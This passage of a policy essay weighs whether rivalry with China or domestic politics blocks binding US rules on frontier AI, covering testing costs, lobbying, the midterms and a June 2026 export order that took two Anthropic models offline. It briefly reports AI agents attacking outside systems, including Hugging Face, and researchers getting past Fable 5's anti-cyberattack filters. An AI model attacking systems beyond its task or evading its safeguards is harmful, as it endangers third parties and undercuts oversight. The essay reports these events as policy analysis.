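American and British government testers disagreed, finding K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, although CAISI notes that this estimate comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and is less certain than its others. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire puts China six to eight months behind overall. All these comparisons use released models, so they miss whatever developers in either country have built but not released.

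McGuire also explains how Chinese companies keep up. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American models. Taking data this way, called distillation, involves sending a rival's model up to millions of queries and training one's own model on the answers. McGuire thinks China is becoming more reliant on American technology.

That affects the size of R. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, slowing the American frontier would slow them too, and a month's delay would shorten the lead by less than a month. A rule that delayed only public release might even help, since foreign companies cannot query an unreleased model. But distillation replaces only part of the training process, so Chinese developers would still advance.

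A lead of seven months can support opposite conclusions, so measuring it more precisely would not settle the disagreement. Abiri considers it too short to be worth any sacrifice of safety, while people who hold the dominance doctrine, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, see it as more reason to hurry.

### What testing would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of regulation. He considered the Californian and New York bills then under discussion, which mainly required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic capabilities and report the results.

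Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test models, had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that a big developer would spend $25 million on testing because it pays higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's next large training run to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested multiplying by ten, which brought his estimate to 1 percent of training costs.

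The result depends heavily on the cost of training. For a developer whose training run costs $2.5 billion, the same spending would come to 10 percent. The tenfold adjustment is also a guess by people he does not name.

Alexander allows another 1 percent for the next round of rules, which he expected to require outside audits and chips that report their location, bringing the total to 2 percent. With ten times China's computing power, the United States could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing with a lead of one to two years. On a logarithmic scale, a 2 percent cost is log(1.02)/log(10), or about 0.9 percent, of a tenfold advantage, so the United States would lose three to six days of its lead.

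Chip exports affect the American lead far more than a delay of a few days would. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing sales of advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about 2 times. Yet David Sacks, the White House adviser who opposed safety rules because of China, also worked to loosen the export controls. Some of his allies argue that selling chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers. Even so, anyone who accepts that risk to the lead will have trouble explaining why safety rules can't be allowed to delay companies by a few days.

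Alexander adds that safety rules might even strengthen the American position. California's law makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He also expects that a modest rule now could prevent a disaster that would lead to much harsher rules.

### When small rules grow

Opponents reply that a first rule usually leads to others. Alexander acknowledged this but thought the next demands would still do little to slow American AI. He expected rules strong enough to slow it substantially to come later, perhaps in the 2030s. Proposals for such rules came about a year after he wrote. By late 2026 members of Congress had proposed powers to block models and halt training, and Amodei wanted a compulsory waiting period. Companies' agents had attacked outside systems in the meantime, so the demands may have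 grown in response to greater danger. Whatever the reason, stronger rules would slow American AI more, which matters to someone worried about China.

The table compares some possible delays with a lead of seven months, on the pessimistic assumption that Chinese developers would continue at full speed.

| Rule for American developers | Delay | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and audits that add 2% to training costs | 3 to 6 days | 1 to 3% |
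| A 30-day government examination before release | 1 month | 14% |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next | 2 to 3 months | 29 to 43% |
| An assessment before release as slow as Ernie Bot's | 6 months | 86% |
| A review before release as slow as a new drug's | 9.9 months | 141% |
| A one-year pause in all development | 12 months | 171% |

The delays before release would set a company back less than they seem to, because it could go on training and using its models internally. A pause on all development would stop that work too, which is why most people who want one, including the campaign group PauseAI, ask for a treaty that would also bind China.

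Rivalry with China is a reasonable objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but a poor reason to reject disclosure and testing, unless one believes that a delay of a few days could decide the outcome. Waiting periods and licensing fall between these cases, and the delay they cause depends on how fast officials work.

### What should happen if this view is right

If rivalry is the main obstacle, rules should tighten when relations ease. The effect should be small if relations improve but both countries keep building as fast as before, and much larger after a verified agreement. The summits of 2026 are therefore only a weak test, but some of the politicians who cited China should still become more willing to regulate as their fear of it fades. If they keep opposing the same bills but give different reasons, rivalry with China was probably not what held them back.

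If this view is right, Washington should also become more reluctant to regulate when the American lead appears to shrink, as it did after the release of Kimi K3, and less reluctant when chip controls tighten. The first rules to pass should be those that slow companies least, but that would be weak evidence for the view, since companies also lobby hardest against the rules that slow them most.

If rivalry with China is the main obstacle, governments outside the rivalry should regulate more than those inside it. The European Union has no lead to lose, so its AI Act fits this prediction, though its later decision to delay some of the rules fits less well. But Europe also has no frontier developer of its own to fight a law, so the domestic obstacles are smaller too. People who blame domestic obstacles would expect strict European rules for that reason alone.

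California is a better test because the two explanations predict different outcomes there. Its legislators are not responsible for national defense or the balance of power with China, but they do have to answer to an industry that employs their voters and pays taxes to the state. If fear of China prevents binding rules, California should be willing to pass laws that Congress will not. If the companies' domestic influence prevents them, strict bills should have at least as much trouble in California as in Congress.

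## The view that domestic obstacles would remain without the rivalry

Many people doubt that better relations with China would bring binding rules in the United States. In the condition B > R + D, they think D is large or B is small, so removing R would change little. Some are critics of the technology industry who want strict rules and think companies bring up China mainly to avoid them. Others are free-market writers who oppose strict rules and would still oppose them if China had no AI developers.

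### A race between American companies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies frontier AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the US-China race for dominance through AI began as a fiction and largely remains one. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost everyone who promotes this one is in the West. He does see a race to AGI, but "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". If he is right, most of the racing takes place under a single government, which could restrain it without Beijing's cooperation.

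His evidence concerns what China's leaders want. In The Wire China in 2025, he and the researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that the leadership had not made it a national target, giving priority instead to spreading AI through the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from May 2026, adds that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and that in the new five-year plan the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power, as a state-led attempt at AGI would require.

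In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that he found no support for this claim in the commission's 793-page report, which mentions AGI only in the passages that recommend building it. He compares the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles, although it had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. Lovely concludes that the commission failed to show that China is racing, but he doesn't claim to know that it isn't.

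A country can still be a serious competitor without aiming at AGI. In a comment that Lovely reprints, the writer Gwern describes a China content to let Americans go first, then copy the results and sell them for less. Moonshot fits that description fairly well if, as the White House says, it trained Kimi K3 partly on data from American models. An American official could reasonably worry about such a follower, but it gives the United States less reason to hurry than a rival that would keep going at full speed if the Americans slowed down.

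### Sincere fears and convenient ones

Fear of China, justified or not, has helped companies a good deal. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described how industry and national security figures used this fear to oppose antitrust and privacy laws and to ask for public money. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper presenting antitrust bills in the House as threats to national security. Twelve former defense and intelligence officials then signed a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Meanwhile, China was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

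AI developers have also cited competition with China to argue for policies they want. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

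The race has also continued without one of its main justifications. Biden's officials restricted chip exports partly because they feared that China might reach AGI first. Several of Trump's advisers do not expect AGI soon, but they still speak of a race and now use it to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible. Transformer has an interest in this debate because its main funder also pays for work on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic, but its account of the policy change does not depend on anyone's motives.

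None of this proves that the companies are insincere, and even a cynical argument can persuade people. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, from 2024, reports the investor Marc Andreessen saying that policymakers who favor regulation start talking about the need to beat the Chinese once he brings up China. If he is right, the argument works because his listeners are afraid, and D might fall along with R if the rivalry eased.

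The law professors Arbel and Tokson take a position between the two camps in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They think the idea of a race gives developers "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety and leads officials to skip the weighing of costs and benefits that they apply to drugs, cars and power plants. Arbel and Tokson argue that the full range of policies becomes available again once officials drop the idea. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) relays a stronger claim, that only an agreement with China would make it possible to control competition between the American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account suggests otherwise, because a race mostly between American companies would continue after such an agreement unless somebody also regulated the companies.

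### The free-market case against frontier rules

Some opponents of rules for frontier AI have reasons that would still apply under any treaty. One is the harm that mistaken rules can do. The legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued in 1984, about antitrust law, that wrongly forbidding a useful practice does more lasting harm than wrongly allowing a bad one, because competitors tend to correct the second mistake but nobody sees the benefits lost through the first. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended a similar principle he calls permissionless innovation, under which people should be free to try new technologies by default and governments should deal with harms as they appear.

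This argument depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do compared with the good a safe one does. Suppose that one new model in a hundred is dangerous, and that examiners catch nine in ten dangerous models but also reject one safe model in twenty. They will block about 5.5 safe models for every dangerous one they stop, so licensing is worthwhile only if a dangerous model would do more than 5.5 times as much harm as a safe one does good. A model that gives bad financial advice may not do that much harm, but one that could help start a pandemic almost certainly would, and competitors could not correct the mistake afterwards. The argument is therefore strong against broad rules for ordinary uses of AI but much weaker against narrow rules for catastrophic dangers, unless one thinks those dangers are imaginary.

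Opponents also fear that rules will protect the largest companies. Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, makes this case on behalf of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A large company can spread compliance work over hundreds or thousands of lawyers, while some startups have no full-time lawyer. When a startup moves an engineer to compliance, that engineer stops improving the product. Perault would prefer that governments regulate only how people use AI, but like Frazier, he would leave any rules on development to Congress. A law could spare startups most of the burden by applying only to developers that spend billions on training, though it would still matter to startups that hope to become such developers and to their investors.

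Licensing also raises concerns about free expression. People use models to write, argue and look things up, so officials who decide which models may be released have some influence over what people can read. China's filing procedure includes checks on political content. Supporters of licensing in the United States want to test models for weapons and loss-of-control risks, not opinions, but opponents doubt that a government with the power to block models would limit itself to those tests.

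That doubt is part of a wider distrust of regulators. Officials will face a public inquiry if they approve a harmful model, but if they delay a useful one, they will rarely hear complaints from the people it would have helped. They therefore have reasons to be slow even if nobody bribes or bullies them. They may also favor friends of the government, as Amodei admits in his proposal for regulation.

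The free-market camp accepts some laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that Congress could pass light rules to address the main concerns. Perault, by contrast, invokes China, warning that Americans will turn to foreign models if state laws hold back American developers. Eased rivalry with China would weaken that part of his case but not the rest.

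### What AI companies spend on politics

Lobbying by AI developers has grown quickly from a small base. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as usual. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links that quarter's rise across the industry to the prospect of more regulation.

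These sums are tiny for the companies. At November's rate, Anthropic takes in $3.53 million of revenue in about 23 minutes. Lobbying totals also do not show what the companies asked for, and Anthropic has lobbied for some rules and against others.

Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The money went mainly to two networks with different goals.

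| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic (at least $20 million), Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Money raised, by the group's own account | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
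| Spending on Alex Bores in New York | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

The fundraising totals come from an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The aims, the largest donations to Leading the Future and the New York figures come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports Amodei's donation and says that Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit arm from spending the company's money on elections.

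AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The tracker Citation Needed attributes $37.6 million of this, a little under half, to Leading the Future's network. Supporters of stronger rules therefore spent about as much on elections as their opponents. This is unusual, and campaign spending alone cannot explain why Congress has passed so little. It also means that much of the case for regulation depends on one frontier developer, which has its own reasons for preferring some rules to others.

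Greg Brockman's position shows how hard it is to sort the donors into supporters and opponents of regulation. He is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, and in November he joined Altman in asking for limits on superintelligence. His donation and that request are compatible if he wants a single set of national rules that OpenAI helped to design.

### Growth, share prices and committees

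The AI industry would have political influence even if it stopped spending on politics. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments defer to business even without lobbying, because companies decide whether to invest and voters punish governments for recessions. AI investment is now large enough to give the industry much of this influence. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. He added that other industries would have grown faster without the boom, perhaps enough to replace half of the lost growth.

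The commitments have grown since then. Anthropic and OpenAI alone have promised to spend more than $1.6 trillion on computing power over several years, equal to about 5 percent of what the United States produces in one year. An order that stopped training for six months would threaten those payments, the construction jobs that depend on them and the pension funds that own shares in the suppliers. A disclosure law would hardly affect them. The size of D therefore depends heavily on the rule. Easing the rivalry between states would not reduce this part of D, and might add to it by reopening the Chinese market to Nvidia.

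Congress adds further obstacles because several committees can claim the same bill. In the House, the Science Committee oversees the standards agency that houses CAISI, the Energy and Commerce Committee covers trade between states, and the Judiciary Committee covers liability. A bill such as SAFE, which combines government evaluators, halting orders and liability, falls partly under all three. A committee chair who gives up a claim to a bill loses influence over the industry and perhaps donations from it.

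A national privacy bill offers a precedent. In 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the House floor. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement too weak. Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, objected that it gave Californians less protection than their state's law. According to the AI Now Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce also warned that the bill could hold American companies back in the race with China. But the bill had already met disagreement between the two chambers and over whether it should override state laws, and both problems would exist without the rivalry with China.

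### Why popular rules can fail

Most Americans want AI developers to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults, including majorities in both parties, said that AI is developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

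The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how a majority like this can lose. A rule might, for example, be worth $10 billion to 250 million adults and cost five companies $1 billion each. The benefit is twice the cost, but it comes to only $40 a person. Hardly anyone will read a bill or telephone a senator for $40, especially if the rule will protect them whether they call or not. Each company, though, has $1 billion at stake, which is reason enough to hire lobbyists, and five companies can easily agree on who pays for them.

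Elections correct this only partly. A voter has one vote for prices, abortion, immigration and everything else, so a legislator can ignore a view that 64 percent hold if few of them would change their vote over it. Polls on AI mostly measure how many people agree, not how much they care. The details of a bill also matter more to companies than to voters. A law that requires audits but lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor would satisfy most people who told a pollster they wanted safeguards.

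The political scientist James Q. Wilson described how diffuse majorities sometimes win anyway. A politician may build a career on the issue, or a scandal may make the danger vivid enough for ordinary voters to care. Both have happened with AI. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, ran for Congress with AI safety as a central issue, and AI agents attacked Hugging Face a few weeks after his primary. AI also differs from Olson's example, in which all the companies are on one side, because Anthropic funds some of the organising that the public would not do for itself.

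### Data centers and safety in the midterms

If AI safety now decides elections, Olson's problem may have gone away without intervention. The election results offer some support for this. Leading the Future's side won in New York when Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge found that by late October the AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future's networks spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

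Graham's opponent, however, criticized her over data centers rather than unsafe models, calling her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also treats anger over data centers as central. People may object to a data center because of electricity bills, water or noise. A legislator could satisfy them by restricting where companies build, without requiring a safety test. Such restrictions might slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer, but nobody would learn from them whether a model was dangerous.

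Republicans also did badly in the election generally. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. The two networks want opposite things, so the candidates' positions on AI probably do not explain those defeats. In July, Axios had judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

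The clearest effect of the midterms may be that legislators fear the industry less. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that cryptocurrency companies owed much of their leverage in Congress to a reputation for ending politicians' careers, which the election results have damaged. AI companies copied this strategy. If members of Congress no longer expect to lose their seats for supporting safety rules, the domestic obstacles to regulation have weakened, even if few voters chose a candidate over that issue.

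### Incidents, elections and company positions

If the main obstacles to regulation are domestic, better relations with China should change little by themselves. Bills would probably still stall in the same committees. Companies that used to cite China would probably talk more about startups and the patchwork of state laws. Free-market writers already make these arguments and would probably continue to. A sharp rise in support for licensing soon after a summit, with no incident or election to explain it, would count against this view.

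On this view, incidents should matter much more than diplomacy, because they raise B and make ordinary voters care. In July 2026, Kimi K3 appeared to shrink the American lead, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fear of China should have made Congress more reluctant to regulate, while the attack should have made it more willing. Members then proposed stronger bills than before, which supports the domestic explanation, though proposing a bill is politically much easier than passing one.

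Elections should matter when they change who can block a bill. Londono expects the new Congress to want stricter rules than the president does, but overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. The next presidential election could therefore do more for binding rules than the midterms did. Company positions should matter too, since legislators can more easily pass a rule that the leading developers request. The first strong federal law would then probably be one that OpenAI and Anthropic could both accept, such as one that mandates testing in exchange for preempting state laws.

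This view also implies that if governments put off rules until relations with China improve, the rules will become harder to pass, because each year more companies, workers and investors will have a reason to oppose them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to control when its dangers are still unclear, and that by the time they are obvious it has become part of the economy.

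## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide. This is the most direct test so far of whether a government can stop a frontier developer. It also complicates the argument about China, because the administration had cited the race with China as a reason to avoid rules before using China to justify restricting an American company.

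### A voluntary scheme with a secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days to test a model's cyber capabilities. According to R Street, Trump dropped that plan after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China, and the final order allowed 30 days. Fear of falling behind China thus helped to shorten the testing period, although the companies also had commercial reasons to want it shorter.

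The order was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

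Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only what the order itself authorises, though critics later treated it as a promise that there would be no licensing. Another clause preserves whatever authority departments already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days later.

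### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off a 24-hour scramble (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access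 to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required the company to have a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreigners living in the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By midnight it had switched both models off for everyone, while its other models stayed online.

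The letter worked within hours, after the request had failed. A company that deliberately breaks American export law risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic could easily afford, but the individuals responsible risk up to 20 years in prison. Unlike the fine in the two-company example, a prison sentence deters executives no matter how much their company stands to earn.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the following Monday, and the two sides then negotiated daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to a source in a Reuters report cited by DW. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his letter Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on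 30 June, after 18 days, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

Besides a repair, the government obtained Anthropic's promise, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), of earlier access to the company's most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

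### Two accounts of the flaw

Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had revealed a few simple software weaknesses, all already known. The company later acknowledged that the model had also shown how to exploit one of them. It repeated the exercise with older and weaker models, and every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese spy agency lost nothing useful when Fable went offline.

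Officials and their allies described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety when it refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the warning. Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

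Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI handles such assessments for the department. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had treated as inadequate.

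Anthropic made a modest repair by training an additional filter. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests.

Rasser objects that the government had no trusted procedure for checking one company's claim about another's product, though he doesn't take Anthropic's side on the technical question. He thinks letting unverified private claims determine public decisions is itself a form of capture.

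The order also gave other developers little guidance on how much care would be enough. By Anthropic's account, it had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, and the government and outside groups had spent thousands of hours testing them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could find the same weaknesses, stayed on sale. Competitors could see that refusing an official request was dangerous, so an order of this kind encourages obedience more reliably than caution.

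### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department usually imposes new controls by publishing a rule, often after public comment. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can act faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular export now needs a licence and takes effect immediately. The bureau had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

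Kessler said these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that this one had not gone through interagency review.

The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the code never leaves the building.

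Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One covers military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick restricted foreigners from every country. The other permits interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked him whether he had followed that provision's notice procedure. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, they also asked what criteria he had applied and whether he had compared these models with others that remained on sale.

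A more basic doubt is whether using a hosted model exports anything. The user sends text to a server and gets text back, while the weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the server. As Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the user abroad gains access to a capability without possessing the technology. Export officials have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their rules, and in 2016 they explained that potential access alone does not count as receiving a technology.

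The government's best answer may be that access to a model resembles a transfer of technology if a foreign company can copy much of the model by questioning it, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. It would be odd to count access to a model as an export because the model could be laboriously copied, yet exempt compiled programs.

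Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, whatever the status of the model that produced it. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and most of their answers have nothing to do with weapons. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would hardly have needed the bill if the law already clearly covered such use.

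The department's case is strongest for the weights, because anyone who obtains them has the technology itself. But restricting access to the weights inside Anthropic would bar the company's foreign engineers from working on the model, and they might be the people it needs to repair a flaw.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The first legal challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It complained of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. Its lawyers argued that the order went beyond both the export control act and the law on economic emergencies. They also argued that a model's answers are informational material, a category that the emergency law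 protects. (Whether the Constitution's guarantee of free speech protects models is a separate and larger question.)

Legion dropped the suit after access returned, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

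A ruling may be hard to get next time as well. Congress exempted decisions under the export control act from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that officials exceeded the law altogether or violated the Constitution. An order that lasts 18 days can also expire before a judge rules on the merits. A developer that will soon want officials to approve its next model also has good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

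Anthropic was willing to sue the same administration over another matter. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on how the armed forces could use its models. A California judge found this to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Some people suspect that the June order was retaliation too. Nothing public proves it, but the government can't easily dispel the suspicion without a published standard.

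### Officials begin to choose the customers

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to a short list of partners on 26 June. The government cleared a broad launch around 8 July.

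OpenAI had not received a letter, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Altman wrote that he did not object to thorough safety testing but did not "like the idea of the government picking the customers".

Some of Trump's allies also objected. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned that the administration would depart "at our peril" from its strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes the dispute as a public split. The administration was therefore restricting American models despite the argument about China, at least for a few weeks, because it had become worried about what the models could do.

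The government's role grew in July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for their lists of early-access partners, which they used to draw up themselves. The White House called participation voluntary. But Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

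### A framework that companies could not photograph

In early August the White House showed selected companies the framework for testing new models that the executive order had called for, but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. The definition of covered models amounts to the government telling developers "you know what I mean", according to a person familiar with the process quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

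The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Smaller developers had already complained in August. Nolan (2026) describes critics who feared that Washington was quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Some developers had been able to suggest changes to a draft, while the rest could not prepare for rules they hadn't seen. This is one way regulation can come to protect the largest companies, and it happened here even though there was no law for them to lobby over.

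Conner argued in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The free-market R Street Institute had reached a similar conclusion in June, when it called the letter to Anthropic the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. They want different remedies. R Street worries about red tape and about foreign customers who will turn elsewhere if Washington can cut them off without notice. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Without such limits, he warns, a president could give his own party early access to a new model or hold back a competitor of a company his family has invested in.

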